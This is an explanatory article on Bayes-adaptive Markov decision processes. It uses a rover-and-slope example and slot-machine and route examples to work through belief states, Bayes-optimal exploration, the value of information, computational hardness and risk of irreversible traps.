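# Bayes-adaptive MDPs, Bayes-optimal exploration and the cost of safety constraints

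## Learning to act in an environment whose rules are unknown

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a decision-maker, called the agent or learner, learns to act well by trying actions and collecting rewards. In Bayesian reinforcement learning, the learner starts with a probability distribution over the environments it might be in and revises it as observations arrive. A Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP) turns this into a planning problem by treating the learner's current beliefs as part of the situation it plans from. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) lists applications of sequential decision-making under uncertainty that range from robotics and game playing to financial portfolios and the design of medical treatments, and in all of them the learner has to act before it knows what its actions do.

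### A known environment

A rover starts at a camp below a ridge. At camp it can take a soil sample, which earns 1 point and leaves it where it is, or it can try to climb the slope. A climb earns nothing, and the rover either reaches the ridge or slides back to camp. On the ridge it takes a better sample, worth 3 points, and is back at camp at the next step.

Suppose first that somebody has surveyed the slope and found that a climb succeeds with probability 0.8. The rover then faces a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states (camp and ridge), a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each action in each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the rover got there. The designer can meet this restriction by including whatever matters in the state. For example,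 *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) describes a racing game as an MDP whose state includes the car's speed and the time since the start as well as the picture of the track.

A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. *Dynamic Programming and Adaptive Processes*, an early report by Bellman and Kalaba (1959), explains why one would want a rule instead of a list of moves drawn up in advance. If the outcome of every action is certain, choosing all the moves at the start gives the same result as choosing them one at a time. If outcomes are random, the two usually differ, because a decision-maker who chooses one move at a time can see where the last move led before making the next.

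To compare policies one needs a single number for a whole stream of rewards. The usual choice is the discounted return,

$$G = R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \dots$$

where $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a point earned ten steps from now counts for about 0.35 of a point today. Discounting keeps the sum finite when the task has no end, and it also creates a reason to hurry: in the racing game the only reward is 1 for finishing, so without a discount a slow lap would be worth as much as a fast one.

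The value function of a policy gives the expected return from each state when the learner follows that policy from there on. The optimal value function, $V^*$, gives the highest expected return that any policy can reach, and it satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big]$$

The value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible next states, for the action that makes this total largest. This definition rests on what Bellman and Kalaba call the principle of optimality: whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions must be optimal for the state it produced. A problem over many steps therefore becomes a chain of one-step problems.

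For the rover this is a short calculation. Sampling at camp forever earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ..., which comes to 10. Climbing whenever it is at camp gives a value $V$ that must satisfy

$$V = 0.9\,[\,0.8\,(3 + 0.9V) + 0.2V\,]$$

and the solution is about 12.6. So the rover should climb. Larger problems call for a computer, and a standard method, value iteration, starts from a guess and applies the right-hand side of the Bellman equation over and over. Starting from zero, the first pass makes sampling at camp look best (1 point against nothing), since it looks only one step ahead. By the second pass climbing is ahead, at 2.34 against 1.9, and it stays ahead.

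This calculation involves no learning, but its answer depends on the survey. If climbs succeeded only half the time, always climbing would be worth 9.3, and the rover would do better to stay at camp. The two policies have equal value at a success probability of 5/9, or about 0.56.

### Taking the survey away

Suppose nobody has surveyed the slope, so the rover does not know which MDP it faces. The Bayesian approach represents this uncertainty as a probability distribution over the candidate MDPs, called the prior. After each observation, Bayes' rule updates the prior to a posterior by reweighting each candidate in proportion to how probable the observation was under that candidate. Both the prior and the posterior are called beliefs.

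The simplest belief is a set of weights on a short list of fully specified tables of transition probabilities. Silver (1963), in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards*, studied this case first. For example, the rover's slope might be either good (climbs succeed with probability 0.8) or bad (0.2), with equal starting weights. One successful climb would then raise the weight on "good" from 0.5 to 0.8, and a second would raise it to about 0.94.

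Often there is no such list, and the success probability $p$ could be anything from 0 to 1. A convenient prior is then the Beta distribution, with density proportional to $p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}$. Its two parameters behave like counts of successes and failures. Each success adds one to $\alpha$, and each failure adds one to $\beta$. The result is again a Beta distribution, so the learner only has to store these two numbers. The average value of $p$ under the belief is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. Beta(1,1) treats all values of $p$ as equally likely and has an average of 0.5. Starting from there, one successful climb gives Beta(2,1), with an average of 2/3, and one failure gives Beta(1,2), with an average of 1/3.

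An action with more than two possible outcomes needs the Dirichlet distribution, which has one count per outcome. As before, the learner adds one to the count of whatever happened. Suppose the rover can also slip into a gully when it climbs the slope. If the counts for ridge, camp and gully start at (1, 1, 1), and the rover reaches the ridge on three climbs and slides back to camp on one, the counts become (4, 2, 1). The expected probabilities are then 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. For a whole MDP, the learner keeps a separate set of counts for every pair of state and action. It can treat unknown rewards similarly using other distributions, and Silver works out versions with gamma and normal priors.

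The counts are easy to work with, but they depend on someone's choices. In the gully example, even the seemingly neutral choice of starting every count at 1 means initially expecting one climb in three to end badly, and it takes 18 climbs without a fall before that figure drops below 5%. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues note that it is also common to assume that the rows are independent of each other. This would be a poor assumption for a rover with two similar slopes in front of it, since any number of climbs on one would leave its belief about the other unchanged. A richer prior can include such connections from the start. In Ghavamzadeh and colleagues' running example of an online shop, it can reflect that a customer who has put one product of a brand in the basket is likely to want more of that brand. However, updating such a prior may no longer be as simple as adding one to a count.

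### Exploration and exploitation

A rover facing the slope without a gully again starts with the belief Beta(1,1). If it plugs the average of 0.5 into the Bellman equation as though it were the surveyed value, it calculates that camp is worth 10 and climbing 9.3, so it stays at camp. Sampling soil there produces no data about the slope, so its belief and calculation never change. The rover never climbs, even if the true probability is 0.8 and it is forgoing about a fifth of the return it could have had. One successful climb would have moved the average past the break-even point.

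An agent that must act in an environment whose rules it doesn't know faces the exploration–exploitation problem. It must choose between exploitation, which means taking the action that looks best on present knowledge, and exploration, which means taking another action to learn what it may reveal. According to *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021), an agent that visits only a small part of its environment decides badly because it knows little, while one that keeps seeking out unfamiliar parts misses rewards it could collect. The problem hardly arises in ordinary supervised learning, where the data don't depend on what the learner does.

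One crude remedy is to act at random some of the time. This produces data, but Amin and colleagues point out that it can lengthen learning and that it makes a real robot repeatedly pick unsafe actions. A learner with an explicit belief can in principle do better, because it can use the belief to work out which observations would change its decision. It also doesn't need a separate exploring mode. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2014), in *Better Optimism By Bayes*, remark that no action in the Bayesian setting is labelled "explore" or "exploit". Those are an observer's words for actions whose consequences are more or less certain. When the rover considers a climb, it has to weigh both the 3 points it may earn and what it will certainly learn about the slope.

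### What data can and cannot remove

After climbing a slope ten thousand times, a rover can estimate very accurately how often climbs succeed, but it still cannot predict with certainty whether the next one will. Data can reduce epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which environment the agent is in, but not aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness within the environment.

The two are easy to confuse because a single forecast combines them. The next climb succeeds with probability 0.5 under both Beta(1,1) and Beta(50,50). But under Beta(1,1) the success rate could be almost anything, and there is a 44% chance that it lies above the break-even point of 5/9. Under Beta(50,50) the rate is probably within a few hundredths of one half, and the chance that it lies above 5/9 is about 13%. Trying the slope is therefore much more likely to change the rover's decision in the first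 case, and a method that keeps only the average cannot distinguish the two cases. Bellman and Kalaba made a similar distinction. They called a deterministic process "zeroth-level" and a process whose random outcomes follow a known distribution "first-level". The rover without a survey faces what they called a "second-level" process, whose outcomes follow a fixed but unknown distribution.

### Mistakes that last

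So far the rover has lost one step when a climb failed. If it cannot get out of the gully, however, the gully is a trap, which is a state or set of states from which the rover can no longer reach high reward. An environment is ergodic if an agent can reach every state from every other state, so no mistake there is permanent, however much reward it loses.

A mistake can carry a large penalty without having permanent consequences. Guez and colleagues built a test from a catalogue of 8,124 mushrooms, in which the agent sees the attributes of one mushroom at a time and decides whether to eat it. The agent gains 5 points for eating an edible mushroom, loses 15 for eating a poisonous one, and scores 0 for ignoring a mushroom. Slightly more than half are edible, so an agent that ate everything would lose between 4 and 5 points per mushroom on average. But eating a poisonous mushroom is not a trap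 in this model, because the next mushroom comes along whatever the agent did with the last one.

A small chance of a permanent trap can outweigh a good deal of ordinary reward. On the surveyed slope, climbs succeed with probability 0.8. If 5 climbs in 100 end in a gully where the rover earns nothing from then on, and the other 15 failures slide back to camp, the value of always climbing falls from 12.6 to just under 10, and camp becomes the slightly better choice. This assumes the rover knows every probability. Without the survey it is worse off, because it has to estimate the risk of the gully from its own climbs, and its first fall into the gully leaves it unable to learn anything more.

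### Where the idea comes from

The mathematics of Bayes-adaptive MDPs is decades older than the name. In a report revised in February 1959, Bellman and Kalaba combined a system's physical state with an "information pattern", and showed that for an unknown success probability this pattern reduces to the numbers of successes and failures so far. They published *A Mathematical Theory of Adaptive Control Processes* in August of that year and *On Adaptive Control Processes* in November. Control engineers studied the same problem in the 1960s under the name "dual control". In his 1963 MIT thesis, Silver put Dirichlet priors, which he called multidimensional Beta distributions, on the rows of a transition table. Martin (1967) turned a 1965 MIT thesis into a book on the subject, *Bayesian Decision Problems and Markov Chains*. The phrase "Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes" appears in the subtitle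 of *Optimal learning*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Massachusetts Amherst by Duff (2002), whom later authors cite for the model.

Duff's thesis also defines the best policy for a learner. In a known MDP, the best policy is the one with the highest value, but in an unknown MDP no policy is best in every possible environment. Staying at camp, for example, is right only if the slope is bad. Duff therefore judges a learner by its expected total reward over the distribution of environments it is likely to meet, including what it earns or forfeits while learning. The policy with the highest expected total is the Bayes-optimal policy. For the rover with the belief Beta(1,1) and no gully, that policy scores between 10 and about 11.0. It scores at least 10 because staying at camp guarantees that much. A rover told the true success probability before setting out would average about 11.0,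 and a rover that has to learn the probability for itself cannot do better.

When does such a learner try the slope, and after how many failures does it stop trying? If its designers also impose a safety constraint, such as a limit on the chance of ending in the gully, how much expected return does it lose?

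## How the belief becomes part of the state

Planning with a fixed average kept the rover at camp because the calculation left out how a climb would change that average. A Bayes-adaptive MDP includes this effect by making the belief part of the state, along with the rover's position. The rover can then plan for what it will learn using the same kind of equation it would use on a surveyed slope.

### Building the model

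A state in the new model is a pair $(s, b)$, called a hyperstate, where $s$ is the physical state and $b$ is the current belief. The rover starts in the hyperstate (camp, Beta(1,1)). A climb takes it either to (ridge, Beta(2,1)) or to (camp, Beta(1,2)). A soil sample at camp leaves it in (camp, Beta(1,1)).

The actions are the same as before, but each transition now has two parts. One is the physical move. The learner doesn't know the true transition probabilities, so it averages those of all the candidate environments under its belief:

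$$\bar P(s' \mid s,a,b) = \int P_\theta(s' \mid s,a)\, b(\theta)\, d\theta$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the unknown parameters. For the rover, it is just the success probability. If the belief is a set of weights on a list of candidates, the integral becomes a weighted sum. With Dirichlet counts, the average is the outcome's share of the total count.

The other part is the change of belief. Given the old belief, the state, the action and the next state, Bayes' rule yields exactly one new belief, $B(b,s,a,s')$. The probability of moving from $(s,b)$ to $(s',b')$ is therefore $\bar P(s' \mid s,a,b)$ if $b' = B(b,s,a,s')$, and zero otherwise.

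If the rewards are known, they stay as they were, because the rover earns the same for a sample whatever it believes about the slope. If they are unknown, the learner averages them under its belief too, and each reward it receives becomes further evidence. With known rewards, the Bellman equation of the BAMDP is

$$V^*(s,b) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \bar P(s' \mid s,a,b)\, V^*\big(s', B(b,s,a,s')\big) \Big]$$

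Compared with the equation for a known MDP, the probabilities are averages and the value on the right belongs to the updated belief. For a rover at camp with the belief Beta($\alpha,\beta$), the equation becomes

$$V(\alpha,\beta) = \max\Big\{10,\;\; 0.9\Big[\tfrac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}\big(3 + 0.9\,V(\alpha{+}1,\beta)\big) + \tfrac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}\,V(\alpha,\beta{+}1)\Big]\Big\}$$

The 10 is the value of sampling soil forever. Sampling leaves the hyperstate unchanged, so if it is the best action now, it will also be best at every later step. The other term is the value of climbing once and then acting optimally given the result.

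This equation doesn't contain the true success probability. The rover knows all the transition probabilities between its hyperstates, even though it doesn't know which slope it faces. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) explains that the dynamics of BAMDPs in general are known, so a planner can in principle solve the model like any other MDP. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Deep, Sparse Sampling* (Grover, Basu and Dimitrakakis, 2020) shows that the solution is the Bayes-optimal policy.

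### Why position alone is not enough

Suppose two identical rovers are at camp. One has reached the ridge on all three of its climbs, and the other has failed on all three. If both started from Beta(1,1), the first now gives its next climb a 4/5 probability of success, and the second gives it 1/5. Their forecasts differ even though they are in the same physical state and considering the same action, so for the learner the process is not Markov in $s$ alone. Past climbs don't change the true success probability, so a rover that knew it could ignore them, but the learner needs them to estimate it.

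The hyperstate restores the Markov property. The forecast of the next physical state depends only on $s$, $b$ and the action, and Grover and colleagues point out that the next belief is uniquely determined once that state is observed. The hyperstate is therefore a sufficient statistic for the history, meaning that earlier events give no further information about the future.

The state can also include the whole history instead of an explicit belief. Guez and colleagues define the BAMDP this way, with states $(s,h)$ where $h$ lists every state and action so far. This works because the prior and the history determine the belief. It also helps with elaborate priors, such as the online shop's assumptions about brand loyalty, where the posterior may have no short formula but the record of what customers did is always available.

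The drawback is that histories leading to the same belief count as different states. A success and a failure lead to Beta(2,2) in either order. Ten climbs can produce 1,024 different sequences of successes and failures but only 11 different beliefs. Guez and colleagues note that replacing histories with unordered counts considerably reduces the number of states. The change only marginally improved their own planner, which searches a tree of possible futures, because the search already tended to concentrate on one of several equivalent paths.

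### How the BAMDP differs from the mean MDP

The BAMDP is easily confused with the mean MDP, a simpler model that uses the same averages. The mean MDP averages transitions and rewards under the current belief, then holds that belief fixed. The rover stayed at camp when it planned with this model. Under a uniform prior, both models give a success probability of 1/2 for the first climb, but their probabilities for the second differ because only the BAMDP updates the belief after the first.

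In the mean MDP, the probability of two successes in a row is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. In the BAMDP, the first success changes the belief to Beta(2,1), so a second success has probability 2/3, and the probability of both is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3.

The BAMDP's answer is correct for a slope drawn from the prior. On a slope with success probability $p$, two climbs both succeed with probability $p^2$, and the average of $p^2$ over all values from 0 to 1 is 1/3. The mean MDP squares the average of $p$, which gives 1/4. For a sequence of any length, multiplying the BAMDP's one-step forecasts gives the probability of the whole sequence averaged over the prior. For ten successes in a row, this is 1/11, whereas the mean MDP gives 1/1024. The mean MDP underestimates the probability of runs of failures just as much. A rover that plans with it treats every climb as a fresh toss of a fair coin, even though the results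 of early climbs help a great deal in predicting later ones.

The mean MDP can give the wrong value even for a policy that never adapts. A rover that climbs whenever it is at camp has a value of 9.3 in the mean MDP, where climbs succeed half the time, but its expected return over slopes drawn from the uniform prior is only 8.6. The expected return is lower because bad slopes reduce the return by more than good slopes raise it. Compared with a slope where half of climbs succeed, one where every climb fails lowers the return by 9.3 points, while one where every climb succeeds raises it by only 4.9.

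The mean MDP is still useful for finding a policy, provided one evaluates that policy properly. Dimitrakakis (2018), in *Tree Exploration for Bayesian RL Exploration*, gets a lower bound on the Bayes-optimal value by taking the policy that is optimal in the mean MDP and averaging its return over the environments in the belief. He gets an upper bound by averaging the return of a learner that knows which environment it is in. For the rover with a uniform prior, these bounds are the 10 and 11.0 found earlier. Neither calculation involves planning over future beliefs, so both are much easier than solving the BAMDP.

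### The unknown parameters as a hidden state

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent cannot see the full state and receives only observations related to it. The online shop is an example if it sees a customer's basket but not their age. The agent keeps a probability distribution over the hidden states, updates it after each observation, and plans with the distribution as its state.

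A BAMDP fits this description if the full state is the pair $(s, \theta)$. The rover sees its position but not the success probability. Unlike in a general POMDP, the hidden part never changes, and Dimitrakakis describes the BAMDP as a POMDP whose unobservable part is stationary. Evidence in a general POMDP can go out of date. For example, a customer's willingness to buy may fade during a visit, so what the shop inferred ten minutes ago may no longer hold. In a BAMDP, the first observation counts for as much as the latest. This is convenient, but it relies on the assumption that $\theta$ is fixed. If rain gradually eroded the slope, a rover that kept adding to the same two counts would become more and more sure of a number that was no longer correct.

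The connection lets BAMDP planners use results from the older theory of POMDPs. For example, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues report that the optimal value over a finite horizon is a piecewise-linear, convex function of the belief. The rover with two candidate slopes shows why. Let $w$ be its weight on "good". Always climbing returns about 12.6 on the good slope and 4.6 on the bad one, so its expected return is roughly $4.6 + 8w$, a straight line. Staying at camp gives a flat line at 10, and the two cross at about $w = 0.68$. A plan that specifies an action after each possible result also has one expected return on each slope, so it gives a straight line too. The optimal value at each $w$ is the height of the topmost line. A planner can therefore store a finite set of lines instead of a separate value for each of infinitely many beliefs. However, the number of plans, and therefore of lines that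 may be needed, can grow very quickly with the horizon.

### How fast the hyperstates multiply

The rover has only one unknown number, so its BAMDP stays small. The Chain, a standard test problem described by Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, has five states in a row and two actions. One action moves the agent a step to the right with probability 0.8 and sends it back to the start with probability 0.2, and the other action reverses these probabilities. Returning to the start gives a reward of 2, and the far end gives 10. If the probabilities are known, a planner needs only five values, one for each state.

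Now suppose the agent knows nothing about the transitions. There are ten pairs of state and action, and each can lead to any of five next states, so the agent has to keep 50 counters. After ten steps it has added 1 to some counter ten times. The number of ways to distribute ten additions over 50 counters is

$$\binom{59}{10} \approx 6.3 \times 10^{10}$$

This upper bound is loose because each step has to begin where the last one ended. From a fixed starting state, every step offers two actions and five possible next states, so ten steps allow at most $10^{10}$ histories and no more than that many sets of counts. Over longer horizons, the bound from the counts is tighter. Twenty steps allow up to $10^{20}$ histories but at most about $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ sets of counts. Both bounds soon exceed what any computer can store.

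Looking far enough ahead makes this worse. In an ordinary MDP, value iteration passes over the same table of states repeatedly. In a BAMDP with counts, the counts only go up, so the agent can never return to a hyperstate once it has learned something. The planner has to pick a horizon, start from the last step and work backwards. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards of at most 3, everything from step 76 onwards is worth at most 0.01 in total, so a rover could stop looking ahead there. Up to 76 climbs lead to just 3,003 pairs of counts, which a computer can work through almost instantly. The same horizon in the five-state problem allows up to about $10^{35}$ sets of counts. Grover and colleagues conclude that exact backward calculation is feasible only for small horizons.

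Prior knowledge affects what the agent believes and can also greatly reduce how much it has to compute. If the agent on the Chain already knows that each action either moves it right or sends it back, there are about a million ten-step histories instead of ten billion. If it also knows that an action works equally often in every state, it needs just four counters, and ten steps produce at most 286 sets of counts.

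Another way to limit the belief is to consider only a short list of candidate environments, but their weights can still take infinitely many values. *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction* (Arumugam and Singh, 2022) assumes that the planner rounds these weights to a finite grid. Plain value iteration then takes time proportional to the product of the numbers of hyperstates, actions, physical states, candidates and steps. Rounding to the nearest hundredth gives 101 possible beliefs with two candidates and about 4.3 trillion with ten.

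### What is known about computational hardness

There are too many hyperstates to list, but complexity theory gives some idea of how much a cleverer method could help. A computer can find the optimal policy for a known MDP with a finite horizon in time polynomial in the size of the problem. For finite-horizon POMDPs, *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis that the problem is PSPACE-complete. This places it among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, which researchers generally expect to take exponential time in the worst case. For an infinite horizon, the paper cites Madani, Hanks and Condon, who showed that computing exact values is undecidable, so no algorithm can do it for every POMDP. A planner can still approximate discounted values by cutting off the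 horizon.

With a finite list of candidate MDPs, a BAMDP is a POMDP whose states are pairs of a physical state and a candidate, so polynomial memory suffices for it too. The hardness results don't automatically carry over, because a special case can be easier than the general problem. The closest evidence comes from multi-environment MDPs, which have a list of candidates but no prior, and where a policy is scored by its return in the worst candidate. Brice and colleagues motivate this objective by pointing out that a policy can perform well on average under an arbitrary prior but poorly in one of the candidates. Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* that the finite-horizon version is PSPACE-complete, even though each candidate would be easy to solve on its own.

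Bovy and colleagues also use an identity that links the two objectives. Write $V_i(\pi)$ for the return of policy $\pi$ in candidate $i$, and $w_i$ for the prior weight on that candidate. If policies may randomise, then

$$\max_\pi \min_i V_i(\pi) = \min_w \max_\pi \sum_i w_i V_i(\pi)$$

The best worst-case return equals the Bayes-optimal return under the least favourable prior. For the rover's two slopes, a prior that puts all its weight on "bad" is least favourable, and the best worst-case policy never leaves camp. A fast exact method for all BAMDPs with a finite list of candidates very probably doesn't exist, because it could be used to solve the worst-case problem, which is hard. With such a method, one could search for the prior with the lowest value, and that search is manageable because the value is convex in the prior.

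These are statements about the worst case, and some BAMDPs are much easier. Multi-armed bandits, which are MDPs with a single state and several actions, have a tractable exact solution known as the Gittins index. Arumugam and Singh propose measuring the difficulty of other BAMDPs by their information horizon, the worst-case number of steps before the agent has nothing left to learn. After that, it can follow the optimal policy for the environment it has identified. If any first action revealed the environment completely, for example, planning would be fairly easy however long the task lasted. The rounding matters here because, in the example of the rover's two slopes, no number of climbs raises the weight on "good" to exactly 1, although five more successes than failures raise it from equal weights to 0.999.

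### Goals that depend on the order of events

Moving memory into the state also works for things other than beliefs. In *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Hau and Abate (2026) apply it to goals written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing sequences of events with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". A goal for the rover might be to reach the ridge eventually, return to camp after that, and never enter the gully. The rover's position isn't enough to determine whether it has met this goal, because a rover at camp may or may not have visited the ridge.

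Hau and Abate convert the formula into an automaton, a simple machine whose state $q$ records progress. The rover's automaton would distinguish between "ridge not yet visited", "ridge visited", "finished" and "failed". The planning state becomes the triple $(s, b, q)$, and the objective becomes the probability of satisfying the formula, averaged over the belief. Adding $q$ makes the state space even larger, so the algorithm constructs these triples only as it needs them. For tasks with continuous states, where counting transitions is infeasible, the belief is a set of weights on several neural-network models of the environment.

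In one experiment, the agent had to visit two targets in order on a slippery ten-by-ten grid while avoiding unsafe squares. It succeeded 99.4% of the time after 75 training episodes, while a comparison method succeeded 96.8% of the time after 125. The comparison method had neither a learned model nor a belief, so the result doesn't show which of the two made the difference. In a more direct test of the construction, the agent had to visit three targets in order. It succeeded 99.8% of the time when the planner's search included $q$ and 7.8% of the time when it didn't. The triple was not sufficient by itself. When Hau and Abate removed the small rewards they had added for intermediate progress, success after the same 75 episodes fell to 5.7%.

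They also tried to reduce how often the agent broke the rules while learning. A cautious version of the agent looked one step ahead and switched to its second-best action if the model gave the best one too high a probability of ending in an unsafe square. Over 40 training episodes on the two-target task, this lowered the average number of violations from 21.5 to 18.7. Each figure had a reported spread of about 2.6, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

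## Why the Bayes-optimal policy explores, and when it stops

With a uniform prior on the slope and a discount factor of 0.9, the rover's Bayes-optimal policy climbs straight away. If the first climb fails, the rover goes back to sampling soil and never climbs again. If the first climb succeeds, it keeps climbing, but gives up if the next two climbs both fail. Working backwards through the BAMDP's Bellman equation gives this policy an expected return of about 10.4, between the bounds of 10 and 11.0 found earlier.

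### What the policy maximises

Let $J_M(\pi)$ be the expected discounted return of policy $\pi$ in environment $M$, counted from the first step. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) defines a Bayes-optimal learner as one that maximises the average of $J_M(\pi)$ over the prior $p(M)$. *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits* (2019) calls this average the "Bayes' return".

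The average return of someone who already knows the environment is a different quantity, and it is never smaller:

$$\max_\pi \sum_M p(M)\, J_M(\pi) \;\le\; \sum_M p(M)\, \max_\pi J_M(\pi)$$

The left side requires one policy for every environment the prior allows, while the right side lets the decision-maker find out which environment it is in before picking the best policy for it. For the rover, the left side is 10.4 and the right side is 11.0. The difference of 0.6 is the value lost by not knowing the slope in advance, and no learner that starts from this prior can avoid that loss.

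A policy is Bayes-optimal relative to a prior. If the rover started from Beta(1,2), its Bayes-optimal policy would be never to climb. A Bayes-optimal policy maximizes expected return under its prior, so it can still do badly on a particular slope. On a slope where every climb fails, the rover with the uniform prior wastes one step and ends with 9 points instead of 10.

### Free information never lowers the value

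A learner should sometimes take an action that looks worse than another, partly because observations have value. A short proof shows that this value cannot be negative when the learner gives up no reward to make the observation.

For a fixed physical state $s$, each plan's expected return is linear in the belief $b$, as the example of the rover's two slopes showed. The optimal value $V^*(s,b)$ is the highest of these linear functions at each belief, so it is convex in $b$, even with an infinite horizon, where there may be infinitely many plans.

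Now let the learner see the result $o$ of some free test. Result $o$ has probability $P(o)$ and turns the belief into the posterior $b_o$. Averaged over the results, the posteriors give back the prior: $\sum_o P(o)\,b_o = b$. Jensen's inequality, which states that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average, then gives

$$\sum_o P(o)\, V^*(s, b_o) \;\ge\; V^*\Big(s, \sum_o P(o)\, b_o\Big) = V^*(s,b)$$

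The left side is the learner's expected value with the test, and the right side is its expected value without it. The left side is at least as large because the learner could ignore the result and follow its old plan, which would earn the same as without the test. The value of information is the difference between the two sides. It is zero if the same plan is best after every possible result, even if the results are surprising.

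The proof assumes that the test takes no time, forgoes no reward and leaves the environment unchanged, and that the learner is free to disregard the result. The average is over the learner's own prior, so a learner with a badly wrong prior can lose reward by acting on accurate data. Even when the conditions hold, a particular result may well lower the reward the learner expects.

Lidayan and colleagues trace the concept to Howard's (1966) work in decision theory and credit Dearden and colleagues (1998) with first applying it to reinforcement learning.

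### Two machines

In practice, a learner usually has to give up a better-looking action to gain information. The smallest problem that shows this trade-off has two slot machines. One always pays 0.6. The other pays 1 with unknown probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The learner starts with a uniform prior on $p$, knows how many steps remain, and does not discount future rewards.

With one step left, the unknown machine has an expected reward of 0.5 and the known one 0.6, so the learner plays the known machine. With two steps left, the learner could try the unknown machine first. Half the time it succeeds, and the learner plays it again because its expected reward has risen to 2/3. Otherwise its expected reward falls to 1/3, and the learner switches to the known machine. The expected total is 0.5 + ½ × 2/3 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.133. Playing the known machine twice gives 1.2, so the learner still starts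 with the known machine.

With four steps left it is. Suppose the first pull succeeds, leaving three steps. The learner pulls again and expects 2/3 from that pull. A second success, which has probability 2/3, raises its estimate to 3/4, and the last two steps are then worth 1.5. A failure brings the estimate back to 1/2, and the learner spends the last two steps on the known machine for 1.2. The three steps are therefore worth 2/3 + 2/3 × 1.5 + 1/3 × 1.2 = 2.067. If the first pull fails instead, the learner plays the known machine three times for 1.8. Trying the unknown machine first is worth

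$$0.5 + \tfrac12 \times 2.067 + \tfrac12 \times 1.8 = 2.433$$

against 2.4 for the known machine throughout.

| Steps left | Known machine throughout | Unknown machine first | Loss on the first pull | Gain on later pulls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.133 | 0.1 | 0.033 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.783 | 0.1 | 0.083 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 2.433 | 0.1 | 0.133 |

The loss on the first pull is always 0.1. The gain is the value of information, which grows with the number of steps in which the learner can use what it found out. So the learner never plays the known machine first and the unknown one later, because pulling the known machine teaches it nothing and leaves fewer steps to use a later discovery.

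The net benefit of 0.033 is only about a tenth of what knowing $p$ in advance would add. A player who knew $p$ would average 0.68 per step, or 2.72 over four steps.

After a failed first pull, the learner returns to the known machine for good. The belief is now Beta(1,2), which leaves a probability of 0.4² = 0.16 that the unknown machine is better. But the learner now expects 1/3 from another pull, 0.267 less than from the known machine, and the information would be worth nothing. Even a success would only raise the estimate to 1/2, and with two steps left the learner would still choose the known machine.

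Whether the learner should stop after one failure depends heavily on how many steps are left. With a hundred left, it could pull the unknown machine again and, if that succeeds, test it six more times and keep it only after at least five successes. This crude plan already beats leaving at once by about 0.5 points, so the Bayes-optimal policy must try again too.

*The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019) traces this kind of problem to Bellman, who in 1956 formulated it with one known machine and an infinite discounted horizon, and proposed solving it backwards. Gluss extended it to two unknown machines in 1962. In 1964 Steck programmed the calculation on a Univac 1105 computer and cut it off after 25 steps. Jacko's own software finds the best first move for two unknown machines with up to 4,440 steps on an ordinary computer with 32 gigabytes of memory.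 Exact Bayes-optimal play is therefore practical for small bandits.

### An untried route

A learner choosing between two machines can always switch back, but a traveller choosing between two routes may not be able to. Suppose the traveller has a discount factor of 0.99 and the known route gives a total discounted reward of 60. The new route gives 100 if it is sound, but with probability $q$ it is not, and the traveller falls into a trap and earns nothing from then on.

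The new route has an expected return of $100(1-q)$, so the Bayes-optimal policy takes it whenever $q$ is below 0.4. At $q = 0.39$, the policy accepts a 39% chance of a return of zero to raise its expected return from 60 to 61. The objective includes only the expected return, so a designer who finds this gamble unacceptable has to change the objective or add a limit on the risk.

Trying the new route would reveal whether it is sound, but this information has no value because a traveller in the trap can't use it. The value of information depends on what the learner can still do afterwards. With the slot machines, a normal pull served as the test, and the learner could act on the result. Here, a test is useful only if it comes before the traveller commits to the route.

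Suppose the traveller can spend one step without reward on an inspection that reveals the truth. It then takes the new route if it is sound and the known one otherwise, so inspecting is worth

$$0.99\,[\,100(1-q) + 60q\,]$$

At $q = 0.1$, inspecting is worth 95.04 and going without inspection is worth 90, so the Bayes-optimal traveller inspects even though nobody has told it to be careful. The delay lowers the expected value by about one point, but the inspection adds six by turning a 10% chance of nothing into a 10% chance of 60.

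The traveller doesn't always inspect. Below a $q$ of about 0.017, the delay outweighs the benefit of inspecting, so the traveller takes the new route immediately. Above about 0.985, the new route is almost certainly unsound, so the traveller takes the known one without looking. Inspecting helps most at $q = 0.4$, where the two routes look equally good, and raises the expected return there from 60 to 83.

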